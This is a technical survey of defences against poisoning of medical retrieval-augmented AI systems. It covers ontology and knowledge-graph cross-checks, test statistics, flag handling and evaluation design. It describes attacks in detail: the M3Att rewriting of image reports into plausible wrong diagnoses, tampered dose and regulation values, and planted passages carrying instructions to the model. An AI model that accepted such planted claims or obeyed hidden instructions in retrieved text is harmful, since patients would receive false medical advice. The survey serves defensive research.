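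A displaced lens in the eye is common in Marfan syndrome. Loeys-Dietz syndrome 1 has overlapping features, but the Human Phenotype Ontology records that a displaced lens is not characteristic of it. A checker can use this record to contradict a passage that attributes the sign to Loeys-Dietz syndrome 1.

Ontologies also arrange diseases in categories, but not always on the same basis. According to *Disease coverage of human genome-wide association studies and pharmaceutical research and development*, the Human Disease Ontology groups diseases by cause, while ICD-10, the international coding system, groups them mainly by clinical appearance. A claim that one disease is a type of another may therefore match one system but not the other.

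HPO's categories help when a passage and an entry differ in how specific they are. Microcephaly (a small head) is a type of abnormal head size, so an entry for microcephaly supports a claim about abnormal head size, but not the reverse. However, two findings can be close in the hierarchy and have opposite meanings. Hypotonia (floppy muscles) and hypertonia (stiff muscles) are two steps apart because both are types of abnormal muscle tone. One of Marchi and colleagues' methods halves a finding's weight at each step, so hypotonia could count as a quarter of a match for hypertonia. Partial matches are useful for finding similar diseases, but a checker that counted them could accept a false symptom.

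Diseases without a genetic cause may be missing altogether. Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, had no HPO entry, so Marchi and colleagues had to build one using a survey from the early 1970s. One table in the survey reported intellectual disability in 89.6% of patients and another in 0.37%, and they used the lower figure.

### What a negative test result means

To interpret a test, a doctor also needs to know how common the disease is among similar patients, how well the test separates people with the disease from people without it, and what else could explain the result.

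A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. *Meta-analysis* (Nishimura, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2007) pooled 50 studies of rheumatoid factor (RF). For IgM, the main type of RF, sensitivity was 69% and specificity was 85%. About 31% of people with rheumatoid arthritis therefore test negative, which refutes the planted claim.

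Later work gives similar figures. *Rheumatoid factor isotypes in rheumatoid arthritis diagnosis and prognosis* (Franceschini, 2023) reports a sensitivity of 68.6% for tests that detect all types of RF together. The review *Rheumatoid Factor* (Togashi, Ishihara and colleagues, 2025) gives 62–87% for established disease but only 41–66% for early disease, when a patient is most likely to be waiting for a diagnosis.

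Bayes' rule turns these figures into the chance that someone with a negative result has the disease. If p is the chance before the test, then

chance after a negative result = p × (1 − sensitivity) / [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity].

Suppose 30% of the people a clinic sees for swollen joints have rheumatoid arthritis. Of 1,000 such people, 300 have the disease, and 93 of them test negative. Of the 700 who don't have it, 595 test negative. So 93 of the 688 people with a negative result, or 13.5%, have the disease.

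The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. The 0.46% is Togashi and colleagues' figure for the world population, while the 30% and 50% are assumptions. The column for early disease uses a sensitivity of 41%, the lowest value in their range.

| Chance before the test | After a negative result | After a negative result, early disease | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46% | 0.17% | 0.32% | 2.1% |
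| 30% | 13.5% | 23% | 66% |
| 50% | 27% | 41% | 82% |

A checker that used the first row would make the planted claim look correct, because 99.8% of people with a negative result don't have rheumatoid arthritis. But the chance of not having it was already 99.5% before the test. Someone who asks about RF probably has painful joints, so the lower rows are more relevant.

It is safer to check a claim that a test "rules out" a disease against the test's accuracy. For a negative result to reduce a 30% chance of disease to 1%, a test with RF's specificity would need a sensitivity of about 98%. All published sensitivities for RF are well below that.

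An attacker could also make the opposite claim, that a positive RF proves someone has rheumatoid arthritis. Togashi and colleagues report that 5–25% of healthy people test positive, as do some people with lupus, hepatitis C and several other conditions. They also cite early studies in which only about 17% of people with joint pain and a positive IgM RF later developed rheumatoid arthritis. A graph helps more with this claim because it may link RF to the other diseases, which would show that a positive result has other possible explanations.

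A graph still can't show how strong the evidence from a test is. It might use the same "associated with" link to connect rheumatoid arthritis to both rheumatoid factor (RF) and another marker, antibodies to cyclic citrullinated peptide (anti-CCP). Nishimura and colleagues found that anti-CCP had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 95%. If a patient has a 30% chance of rheumatoid arthritis before testing, a positive anti-CCP result raises it to 85%, while a positive RF result raises it to 66%.

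When a finding in HPO is a test result, its frequency among people with the disease is the test's sensitivity. These entries can't provide the test's specificity because they don't describe people without the disease. A developer would have to compile a separate table from published reviews, with a field each for the test, disease, stage, patient group, sensitivity and specificity.

The table should store frequencies as ranges. For example, a passage stating that 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis have rheumatoid factor (RF) disagrees with the pooled figure of 69% but fits the range for established disease, so the check shouldn't flag it.

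### Checking ChatGPT's links

Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025), in *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, used ontologies and PubMed to check medical links that ChatGPT generated. They asked it for pairs linking a disease to a symptom (5,466 pairs), a gene (5,008) or a drug (2,625). Software first looked up each term's name and synonyms in an ontology for that kind of term. It then searched PubMed for abstracts from three periods that contained both terms.

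| Type of pair | Symptom, gene or drug found in its ontology | Pairs found in abstracts, 2009–2014 | Pairs found in abstracts, 2020–2024 | Average abstracts per pair, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and drug | 91% | 86% | 90% | 107 |
| Disease and gene | 80% | 83% | 89% | 214 |
| Disease and symptom | 61% | 49% | 62% | 31 |

At least 97% of the disease names in each set had a match. Symptoms matched least often, largely because ChatGPT used everyday or overly detailed wording. For example, it wrote "itchy blisters" where the ontology had "blister", and it combined a bull's-eye mark and a rash in one symptom.

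Looser matching would help with blisters, but some of the study's other examples are not synonyms. Hamed and colleagues pair "sad mood" with "depression" and "seizures" with "febrile convulsion". Many people feel sad without having depression, and a febrile convulsion is only one kind of seizure. A linker that treated these pairs as synonyms could turn a true claim into a false one.

The ontologies in this study could confirm only that a term exists. The paper's sample of disease–drug pairs contains breast cancer, asthma and high cholesterol, along with carbamazepine (an epilepsy drug), zidovudine (an HIV drug) and fluoxetine (an antidepressant). None of these drugs is a standard treatment for any of these diseases, but all six terms are real, so a planted passage that recommended zidovudine for asthma would pass the check.

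The PubMed search is also weak evidence. It counts a pair as verified if a single abstract contains both terms, even if that abstract reports that the drug failed. Hamed and colleagues acknowledge that their search doesn't examine what an abstract says about a pair, and that a missing pair is unverified rather than wrong. So the 90% for drugs is the share of pairs that appear together in at least one abstract, and it doesn't measure ChatGPT's accuracy.

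The study did not test deliberately false pairs, so it is unclear how many of them the search would accept. The rise in coverage over time is also hard to interpret, because a larger literature will contain more pairs whether or not the links are true.

Hamed and colleagues also had four ChatGPT models write about 5,000 abstracts each and searched them for the same pairs. GPT-4o's abstracts contained 28.5% of the disease–symptom pairs, but GPT-4's contained only 1.8%. This test measures consistency between outputs, not accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake. ChatGPT often supplied invalid or duplicate identifiers for its terms, so a checker should look up the identifiers itself.

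### A graph for rare diseases

Rare genetic diseases suit a graph better, because specialists already describe many of them as lists of standard findings. In *Graph retrieval augmented large language models*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a graph of facial features and rare genetic diseases from HPO, with 6,143 nodes and 19,282 links. They gave eight language models access to it in two ways: the model wrote an exact database query, or software searched for entries with similar embeddings.

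The models then diagnosed 100 published cases that were in the graph and 100 cases from a specialist database that were not. The table shows their average accuracy when they had to name the disease without a list of options.

| | No graph | Exact query | Similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the graph | 54.6% | 75.7% | 87.7% |
| Cases not in the graph | 41.8% | 48.3% | 63.6% |

The second row is a better guide to accuracy on new patients, because the graph has nodes for individual patients and articles, and a model may sometimes have found the published case itself. Similarity search still improved accuracy on the unseen cases by about 22 percentage points. The exact query's average was lower partly because one old model, Gemini-pro, rarely wrote a valid query.

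The experiment used the graph to inform a diagnosis, not to screen out false text, and the best method for diagnosis may be wrong for screening. Song and colleagues note that similarity search treats the genes ARID1A and ARID1B as close matches, whereas an exact query distinguishes them. A loose match can point a doctor towards a related disease, but a check that accepts loose matches could miss a planted passage that swaps one gene for the other.

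Even this specialised graph has gaps. When the researchers asked which facial features go with which diseases, the models' answers covered on average at most 38.9% of the key points in the reference answers, up from 11.5% without the graph. The graph also made the answers more consistent, but Song and colleagues warn that they are just as consistent when the retrieved information is wrong.

### Planted reports that are wrong but plausible

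Yang and colleagues asked two doctoral students in medicine to find poisoned texts from M3Att, an attack on systems that retrieve medical images together with their written reports. The paper appeared at ACL 2026, a language-processing conference. The attack makes small changes to images so that the system retrieves them for many questions, and rewrites the reports to be wrong but believable. A rewrite may change the stated severity of a finding, replace the diagnosis with one that looks similar on a scan, or make follow-up seem more or less urgent.

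Yang and colleagues chose this approach because they expect models to correct or reject blatant medical errors. They don't test this directly, since they never compare subtle and blatant errors in otherwise identical reports. Mo and colleagues' results count against this expectation, because their models mostly accepted trial reports in which a household object or a poison had replaced the treatment. Subtle errors may still be harder for a person or a filter to notice.

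The test covered five models and five collections of chest X-rays and tissue images. Planted false entries made up less than 1% of the store and lowered performance by 8.78% on average. That average includes many questions for which the system retrieved nothing false. On one X-ray collection, a planted entry ranked first for 32.6% of questions and in the top five for 75.9%.

The effect was larger when the system retrieved a planted entry. On true-or-false questions about another X-ray collection, GPT-5 scored 50.0 with planted reports, 61.3 with no retrieval and 73.2 with a clean store, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. GPT-5 therefore did worse with the planted reports than with no documents, though the comparison is rough because the 50.0 covers only questions for which the system retrieved a planted entry.

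Yang and colleagues tried seven filters, which checked for unusual images or text, poor agreement between an image and its report, or suspicious retrieval scores. The filter that most reduced top-five retrieval of planted entries compared images with reports, but a planted entry still appeared in the top five for 57.9% of questions. None of the filters used a database, ontology or knowledge graph, so a structured cross-check is untested against M3Att.

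Checking links between diseases and symptoms in a knowledge graph will probably fail to expose a false diagnosis. Suppose a planted report changes a patient's diagnosis from viral pneumonia to pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). Both can cause hazy patches on a chest X-ray, so a graph could correctly link the patches to either disease. The false claim is that this particular patient has oedema, and a general medical database contains nothing about the patient.

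Adding frequencies may not help. For two possible diseases A and B, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | finding) / P(B | finding) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(finding | A) / P(finding | B)].

M3Att picks a replacement disease that is about as common as the real one and shares its visible features. Both ratios on the right are then close to 1, so even perfect figures would leave the two diagnoses about equally likely.

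Changes in severity are just as hard to check, because no ontology entry records whether the fluid on one patient's scan is "moderate" or "massive". A phrase such as "cannot rule out cancer" is harder still, because it may be literally true and still lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Checking against a guideline database might catch some bad follow-up advice, such as a six-month wait after an urgent finding. But if the report also understates the finding, the wait may match the guideline. The hospital would then have to compare the stored report with the signed original or ask a radiologist to reread the scan.

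## Acting on flags and testing the whole defence

When a check flags a passage, the system can drop the passage, cut out the suspect claim, show the conflict to the language model, answer from the database instead, or refer the question to a person. Each response does some harm when the flag is wrong, so the choice depends largely on how often that happens.

### How many flags are false alarms

Alber and colleagues' knowledge-graph screen had a recall of 91.9% and a specificity of about 44%. If it examined 10,000 retrieved passages, 100 of them planted, it would catch about 92 of the planted ones and wrongly flag about 5,500 of the others. Its precision would be about 1.6%, since only 92 of roughly 5,600 flagged passages would be planted.

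The passages that survive would be cleaner than before, with 8 planted ones among 4,364 (0.18%, down from 1%).

A check that flags only contradictions, rather than every claim missing from the graph, raises fewer false alarms but misses more planted passages. The table below estimates both effects using assumptions from earlier sections. The reference source covers 60% of the false claims and the software extracts 74% of them correctly, so the check catches 44 of 100 passages that contain one falsehood each. Extraction errors make 2.6% of true claims look contradicted.

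| Rule | Planted passages caught (of 100) | Harmless passages flagged (of 9,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag any missing claim | 92 | 5,544 | 1.6% |
| Flag contradictions among all ten claims in a passage | 44 | 2,293 | 1.9% |
| Flag contradictions among the two claims that bear on the question | 44 | 508 | 8% |
| As above, then compare each flagged claim with its original sentence | 44 | 51 | 46% |

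The last row is based on the optimistic assumption that the comparison removes nine in ten false contradictions and no real ones. Flagging only contradictions barely improves precision by itself. Most of the gain comes from checking fewer claims and rechecking the ones that fail, but the number of missed passages rises from 8 to 56.

Precision is much higher for a question under attack. If four of the ten passages retrieved for it are planted, about half of the original screen's flags are right. But the system can't identify in advance which questions are under attack.

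### What to do with a flagged passage

Dropping a flagged passage is simple and keeps any false claim in it away from the model. But if each harmless passage has a 44% chance of passing the check, a system that retrieves five of them keeps about two on average. Assuming errors are independent, it keeps none for roughly 6% of questions.

Discarding accurate passages may also make an attack easier. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) added texts containing the correct answers to several document stores. On Natural Questions, the success rate of one version of PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11% with a medium-sized addition and to 3% with a large one. A filter that removes correct texts could raise the success rate, because the planted passages it misses would compete with fewer correct ones.

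Cutting out only the suspect claim preserves the rest of the passage, but it can make accurate advice harmful. For example, an accurate leaflet might read, "Methotrexate is taken once a week. Some websites advise taking it every day. This is dangerous." If the software misses the context and removes the middle sentence, the remaining text reads as a warning against the correct weekly dose. A planted passage may also contain other falsehoods that the database doesn't cover, and one contradicted claim is a good reason to distrust the rest of the passage. Cutting therefore makes more sense for a passage from a known publisher than for one of unknown origin.

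A system can instead leave the passage in and show the model the conflicting database entry. This makes sense when the passage might report a new finding, but the model may still repeat the passage's claim. The closest evidence comes from tests of general warnings. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, telling Llama-3-8B, a small older model, to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the share of answers endorsing the attacker's claim from 35% to 61%. The test used one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

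Newer models may respond better to such instructions. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested InstructRAG, which also tells the model to examine retrieved text critically. It reduced the average success rate of attacks against GPT-5.2 from 73% to 20% across five attacks and three question sets. Neither instruction told the model which claim was in doubt or what the right value was, so a note that gives both might work better. The note should include the date and source of the database entry, since an attacker may present a planted passage as newer.

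Answering from the database works well for a narrow question, such as how often people with arthritis take methotrexate, because the model only has to put the entry into a sentence. But the database must be current and cover the question, including any condition that changes the answer. If it still had the old metformin rule, the system would repeat the error with no newer passage to correct it.

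Hospital experience with drug alerts suggests that people may dismiss many of the flags referred to them. Zheng, Chua and colleagues, in *From Guardrails to Compilers*, cite override rates of about 90% for alerts that ignore the patient's circumstances. The rate was 95.2% at the two Saudi hospitals described earlier, but far lower for the small Chinese rule set. If reviewers dismissed flags on planted passages at the Saudi rate, they would act on only four or five of the 92 that the screen caught. The comparison is rough because many of the overridden alerts were probably unimportant.

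Workload also matters, because at 30 seconds per flag, reviewing 5,636 flags would take 47 hours, while reviewing the 95 flags from the most selective rule in the table would take about 48 minutes.

Tailoring alerts seems to help. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 trial in which alerts that took account of a patient's medical record led intensive care staff to give fewer high-risk drug combinations. A passage check could similarly use the patient details in the user's question and raise a flag only when the claim could change the answer.

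People can also trust software too much. Zheng and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which plausible but wrong suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the doctors had training in AI. A reviewer should therefore see the passage and the database entry side by side, not just a verdict. A website for the public may have no clinician available, in which case referring a question to one amounts to declining to answer it.

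Zheng and colleagues propose software, not yet built, that would block violations of firm contraindications. It would let doctors depart from softer recommendations if they gave a reason and signed it, and would log the decision.

A passage filter could use a similar division. If a passage contradicts a firm rule, such as the weekly schedule for methotrexate in arthritis, the system drops it and answers from the database. If it contradicts a softer entry, the system gives the model both the passage and the entry. The system keeps "not covered" claims, labels them, and looks for a second independent source before relying on them.

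### Testing with the check on and off

No published study appears to have tested a structured cross-check on retrieved medical passages when some of them are planted. Searches of preprints, PubMed and the web in December 2026 found none. *MedRAGChecker* comes closest, but it checks answers rather than retrieved passages, and its tests included no planted text.

A good model for such a test is the design in *Prevented is Not Protected*, which runs every question under four conditions: a clean store and a poisoned one, each with the defence off and on. The question, the attacker's answer and the language model stay the same throughout. On the poisoned store, the defence's net benefit is

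N = P − J,

where P is the share of questions for which it removes the attacker's answer, and J is the share for which it introduces that answer.

J can be large. TrustRAG filters retrieved passages and resolves conflicts using the model's own knowledge. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, it removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others, so its apparent benefit was zero.

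That result came from a program that searched each response for the attacker's words. When the researchers read the 40 responses that had changed, 16 of the 20 removals were real, but only 6 of the 20 introductions were. The other 14 responses mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. When a language model was used to judge what each response endorsed, the count was 35 successes without TrustRAG and 11 with it.

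The judge's verdict on TrustRAG's answers was inconclusive for 147 of 200 ordinary HotpotQA questions, compared with 80 without a defence. TrustRAG may therefore be avoiding errors by giving vague answers. People should read a sample of responses, especially those that change when the defence is on.

A test for a medical cross-check could go as follows:

1. Make a clean document store and a copy with one, three or five planted passages per question.
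2. Change one fact in each planted passage. Include doses that are too low as well as too high, and invented dangers as well as denied ones.
3. For each planted passage, put a true passage on the same subject and in a similar style into both stores. Some should report new drugs or good off-label uses that the database lacks.
4. Run every question under all four conditions, several times each.
5. Report results separately for doses, interactions, contraindications, side effects and diagnostic tests, along with the database's coverage of each.

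Some of the true passages should report only a correlation. MedRAGChecker warns that such passages can seem to support a treatment claim when they don't justify one, so a checker that reads them as claiming that a treatment works might reject honest research.

| Measure | Where to count it |
|---|---|
| Planted passages caught | Poisoned store, check on |
| True passages lost | Both stores, check on |
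| Attack success rate | Poisoned store, check off and on |
| Answers that lack the correct fact | All four conditions |
| Refusals | All four conditions |
| Accuracy, with a refusal counted as wrong | All four conditions |

The test needs to be large to support claims about each type of error. If no attacks succeed in 200 questions, the true success rate could plausibly still be as high as 1.9%. If none succeed in only 50 questions about interactions, the upper limit is about 7%. Estimating the false alarm rate also takes many harmless passages. If the check flags 10 of 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%, a wide range for a system that handles thousands of passages a day.

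### Tampered values in building regulations

Building regulations, like dose tables, contain exact values that an attacker can change, and a researcher can then check whether the wrong value reaches the answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about UK building standards. It is a master's thesis, but an unusually careful one that fixed its main hypotheses and success criteria before the first attack.

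The system, LightRAG, retrieves passages and builds a knowledge graph from the same documents. The test had 150 questions, most of them about specific values. In one case, fabricated text reduced the required height of a roof-edge barrier from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm. An attack counted as successful only if the answer omitted the correct value, contained the attacker's value and was not a refusal.

With five planted passages per question, the attack on text retrieval succeeded for 33 of the 150 questions (22%), but about 60% of the answers lacked the correct value. The attack success rate alone would not capture much of this damage, so the table of measures above also includes answers that lack the correct fact.

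The thesis then tested three defences in every combination, using a different attack that planted misleading relations to get them into the knowledge graph. The first defence favours documents on an official list and pushes unlisted ones out of the model's prompt. The second compares numbers in the knowledge graph with a table of 145 official values and deletes links that conflict with it. The third compares each sentence of the answer with its cited evidence and withholds the answer if the evidence doesn't confirm it. Here are the results for five of the eight combinations, with refusals counted as wrong.

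| Defences in use | Attack success rate | Refusals, poisoned questions | Correct, poisoned questions | Correct, clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Official list | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Table of values | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Evidence check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Official list and evidence check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

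The last combination has the lowest attack success rate in the table, but it answered fewer than half as many poisoned questions correctly as the system with no defence, and it severely reduced accuracy on clean questions. He therefore argues that an attack success rate of zero is not evidence of detection unless the refusal rate is reported with it.

Neither defence in that last row detected a falsehood. The official list excluded planted documents because they were not on it, regardless of their content. In the main experiment, the evidence check never found a contradiction. It withheld answers because it could not confirm them, much as a knowledge-graph screen flags a true claim missing from the graph.

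The table of values is the part most relevant to medicine because it is a structured cross-check. It had no measurable effect, partly because it deleted links from the graph but left the planted passages in the text that the model read. Those passages also misstated when a rule applied, not the number itself, so there was often no wrong number to detect. The table also covered only 74 of the 150 questions.

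A medical check could fail in the same ways. It has to act on the text that reaches the model and compare conditions as well as values. A planted passage might correctly describe a daily methotrexate schedule for cancer, then falsely claim that it also applies to arthritis. Checking the passage against a plain list of valid doses would not expose the false claim.

The official list performed well, but the clean questions were an easy test because every legitimate document was already listed. A further experiment added a genuine 2026 amendment that was not on the list. The filter blocked the amendment's passages, but the system still answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was listed. The amendment's wording had reached the model through descriptions in the knowledge graph. Planted text reached the model the same way, so a medical system that builds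 a graph from its own documents would need to check those descriptions too.

In tests with three fabricated amendment notices, all 18 answers presented the false value as current. Many also gave the true value as the old rule, and the scoring wrongly marked these as correct. A planted medical passage could cause the same error by claiming that new guidance has replaced the weekly dose. Scoring should therefore be based on which value the answer presents as current.

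Readers would have had trouble spotting the errors on their own. With the knowledge graph under attack and no defence in use, accuracy among answered questions fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly worded answers fell by only 4.3 points.

The experiment used one system, one language model and a small, tidy collection of official documents, so the percentages may not carry over to medicine, but the case for reporting refusals doesn't depend on them.

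### Defences that use no medical database

Several defences check for signs of planted documents without using any drug information. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared some of them on three sets of general-knowledge questions, with one planted document per question. The defences included TrustRAG; RobustRAG, which answers from separate groups of passages and combines the results by voting; and AstuteRAG, which prompts the model to reconcile the passages with information from its training. The table averages the published success rates over five attacks and the three question sets.

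| Model | No defence | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 57% | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 53% | 16% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 46% | 33% | 9% | 43% |

RobustRAG was the most consistent. AstuteRAG was excellent with GPT-5.2 and nearly useless with DeepSeek-V4-flash, so developers need to test a defence on the model they plan to use before choosing it. AstuteRAG may also work less well for rare or new drugs, because any model is likely to have less information about them.

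The scoring method affects how defences rank. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any response containing the attacker's answer as a successful attack, which penalises a defence whose responses mention the false claim in order to reject it. *Prevented is Not Protected* used a judge and found the opposite ranking. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, the judge found that 11% of TrustRAG's responses endorsed the attacker's answer, compared with 38% for a method adapted from RobustRAG. With five planted passages, the figures were 10% and 71%. The adapted method relies on voting across passages, which can't help much when most of them are planted.

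The number of planted passages matters for other defences too. Two detectors in the same paper looked for unusual patterns in retrieval scores. Each intercepted 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA when there was one planted passage per question, but neither intercepted any of the 96 when there were five, because a planted passage no longer stood out from the rest.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the fact that when an attacker plants many passages for one question, they tend to resemble each other. The software retrieves ten passages, groups similar ones and removes the most suspicious group. With five planted passages per question, it removed 87% to 100% of the planted passages it retrieved and up to 10% of the harmless ones. But it only removes groups of at least three, so a lone planted passage would normally get through. In medicine it might also remove good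 evidence, since accurate passages about a standard dose may be almost identical.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences against 13 attacks, with less encouraging results. Methods for detecting planted text did little to stop most attacks. Combined methods did better but gave only partial protection.

Provenance checks verify a document's source. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) requires publishers to sign their documents digitally and blocks any document without a valid signature. It also compares new documents with trusted ones. No attacks succeeded against the full system in 200 questions, but 17.5% succeeded when an insider altered a document already in the store.

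This was a small test, with 500 passages and simulated signatures, and attacks on the undefended system succeeded only 8% to 13% of the time. The comparison with trusted documents is also crude, because it treats a new document as a possible contradiction if it is similar but not nearly identical to a trusted one. That could be true of almost any legitimate paper on the same subject.

For a hospital with a fixed set of guidelines, an approved list of sources is probably the best first defence. It takes few resources, and it prevented most of the harm in the building-regulations test. A store that takes in journal abstracts or web pages has no such list, and a journal's name doesn't guarantee that a paper is true. A structured cross-check is more useful there because it can flag a false dose regardless of who published it or how many copies the attacker planted.

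### Attackers who know about the check

An attacker who knows that a system checks claims against a database has a reason to avoid claims the database can contradict. The building-regulations thesis tested a version of this in which the attacker knew which values the official table covered and falsified one it did not. Forty of the 72 questions had no suitable value, and only 1 of 96 attempts on the rest succeeded, even with no defence in place. A falsehood usually has to bear directly on the question to change the answer, which limits an attacker's ability to avoid what the database covers.

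Attackers have more opportunities in medicine because many medical questions have no single official answer. Databases contain little about which of two acceptable drugs to try first, for instance, or about most supplements. Defences that don't use databases have a similar limitation. *RAGuard* (2026) excludes attacks on questions with several acceptable answers because its method depends on whether the model's answer stays stable. In M3Att, Yang and colleagues exploit the ambiguity of diagnosis.

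Some planted passages contain instructions to the model instead of medical claims, so a claim extractor would find nothing to check. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, hidden instructions are often a more pressing risk for deployed systems than poisoned training data. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' test, an attack that worked like an instruction succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 91% to 99% of cases without a defence and in 7% to 9% with AstuteRAG. A structured cross-check needs a separate filter for such text.

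Extra layers of defence can also help against attackers who adapt, though these layers may be slow. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who knew the design of their filter and reworded the planted text to evade part of it. A final step, in which a language model checked the evidence for consistency, reduced attack success from 32% to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds to each question.

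Emphasis is harder to check. A passage can describe a rare side effect at length and mention the drug's main benefit in half a sentence. Every claim in it may be true and supported by a database. If the reference source records how common the side effect is, the system can add that figure to the prompt, but it can't show that the passage is false.

An omission leaves even less to examine. A passage might give the correct weekly dose of methotrexate and never mention pregnancy. This is weak evidence of an attack, because an honest paragraph about dosing may leave out pregnancy too. The system can look up each drug the answer recommends and add any missing serious warnings, without deciding whether the passage is an attack. It should add only firm contraindications that could apply to the user, because readers will soon learn to skip a long list of warnings.
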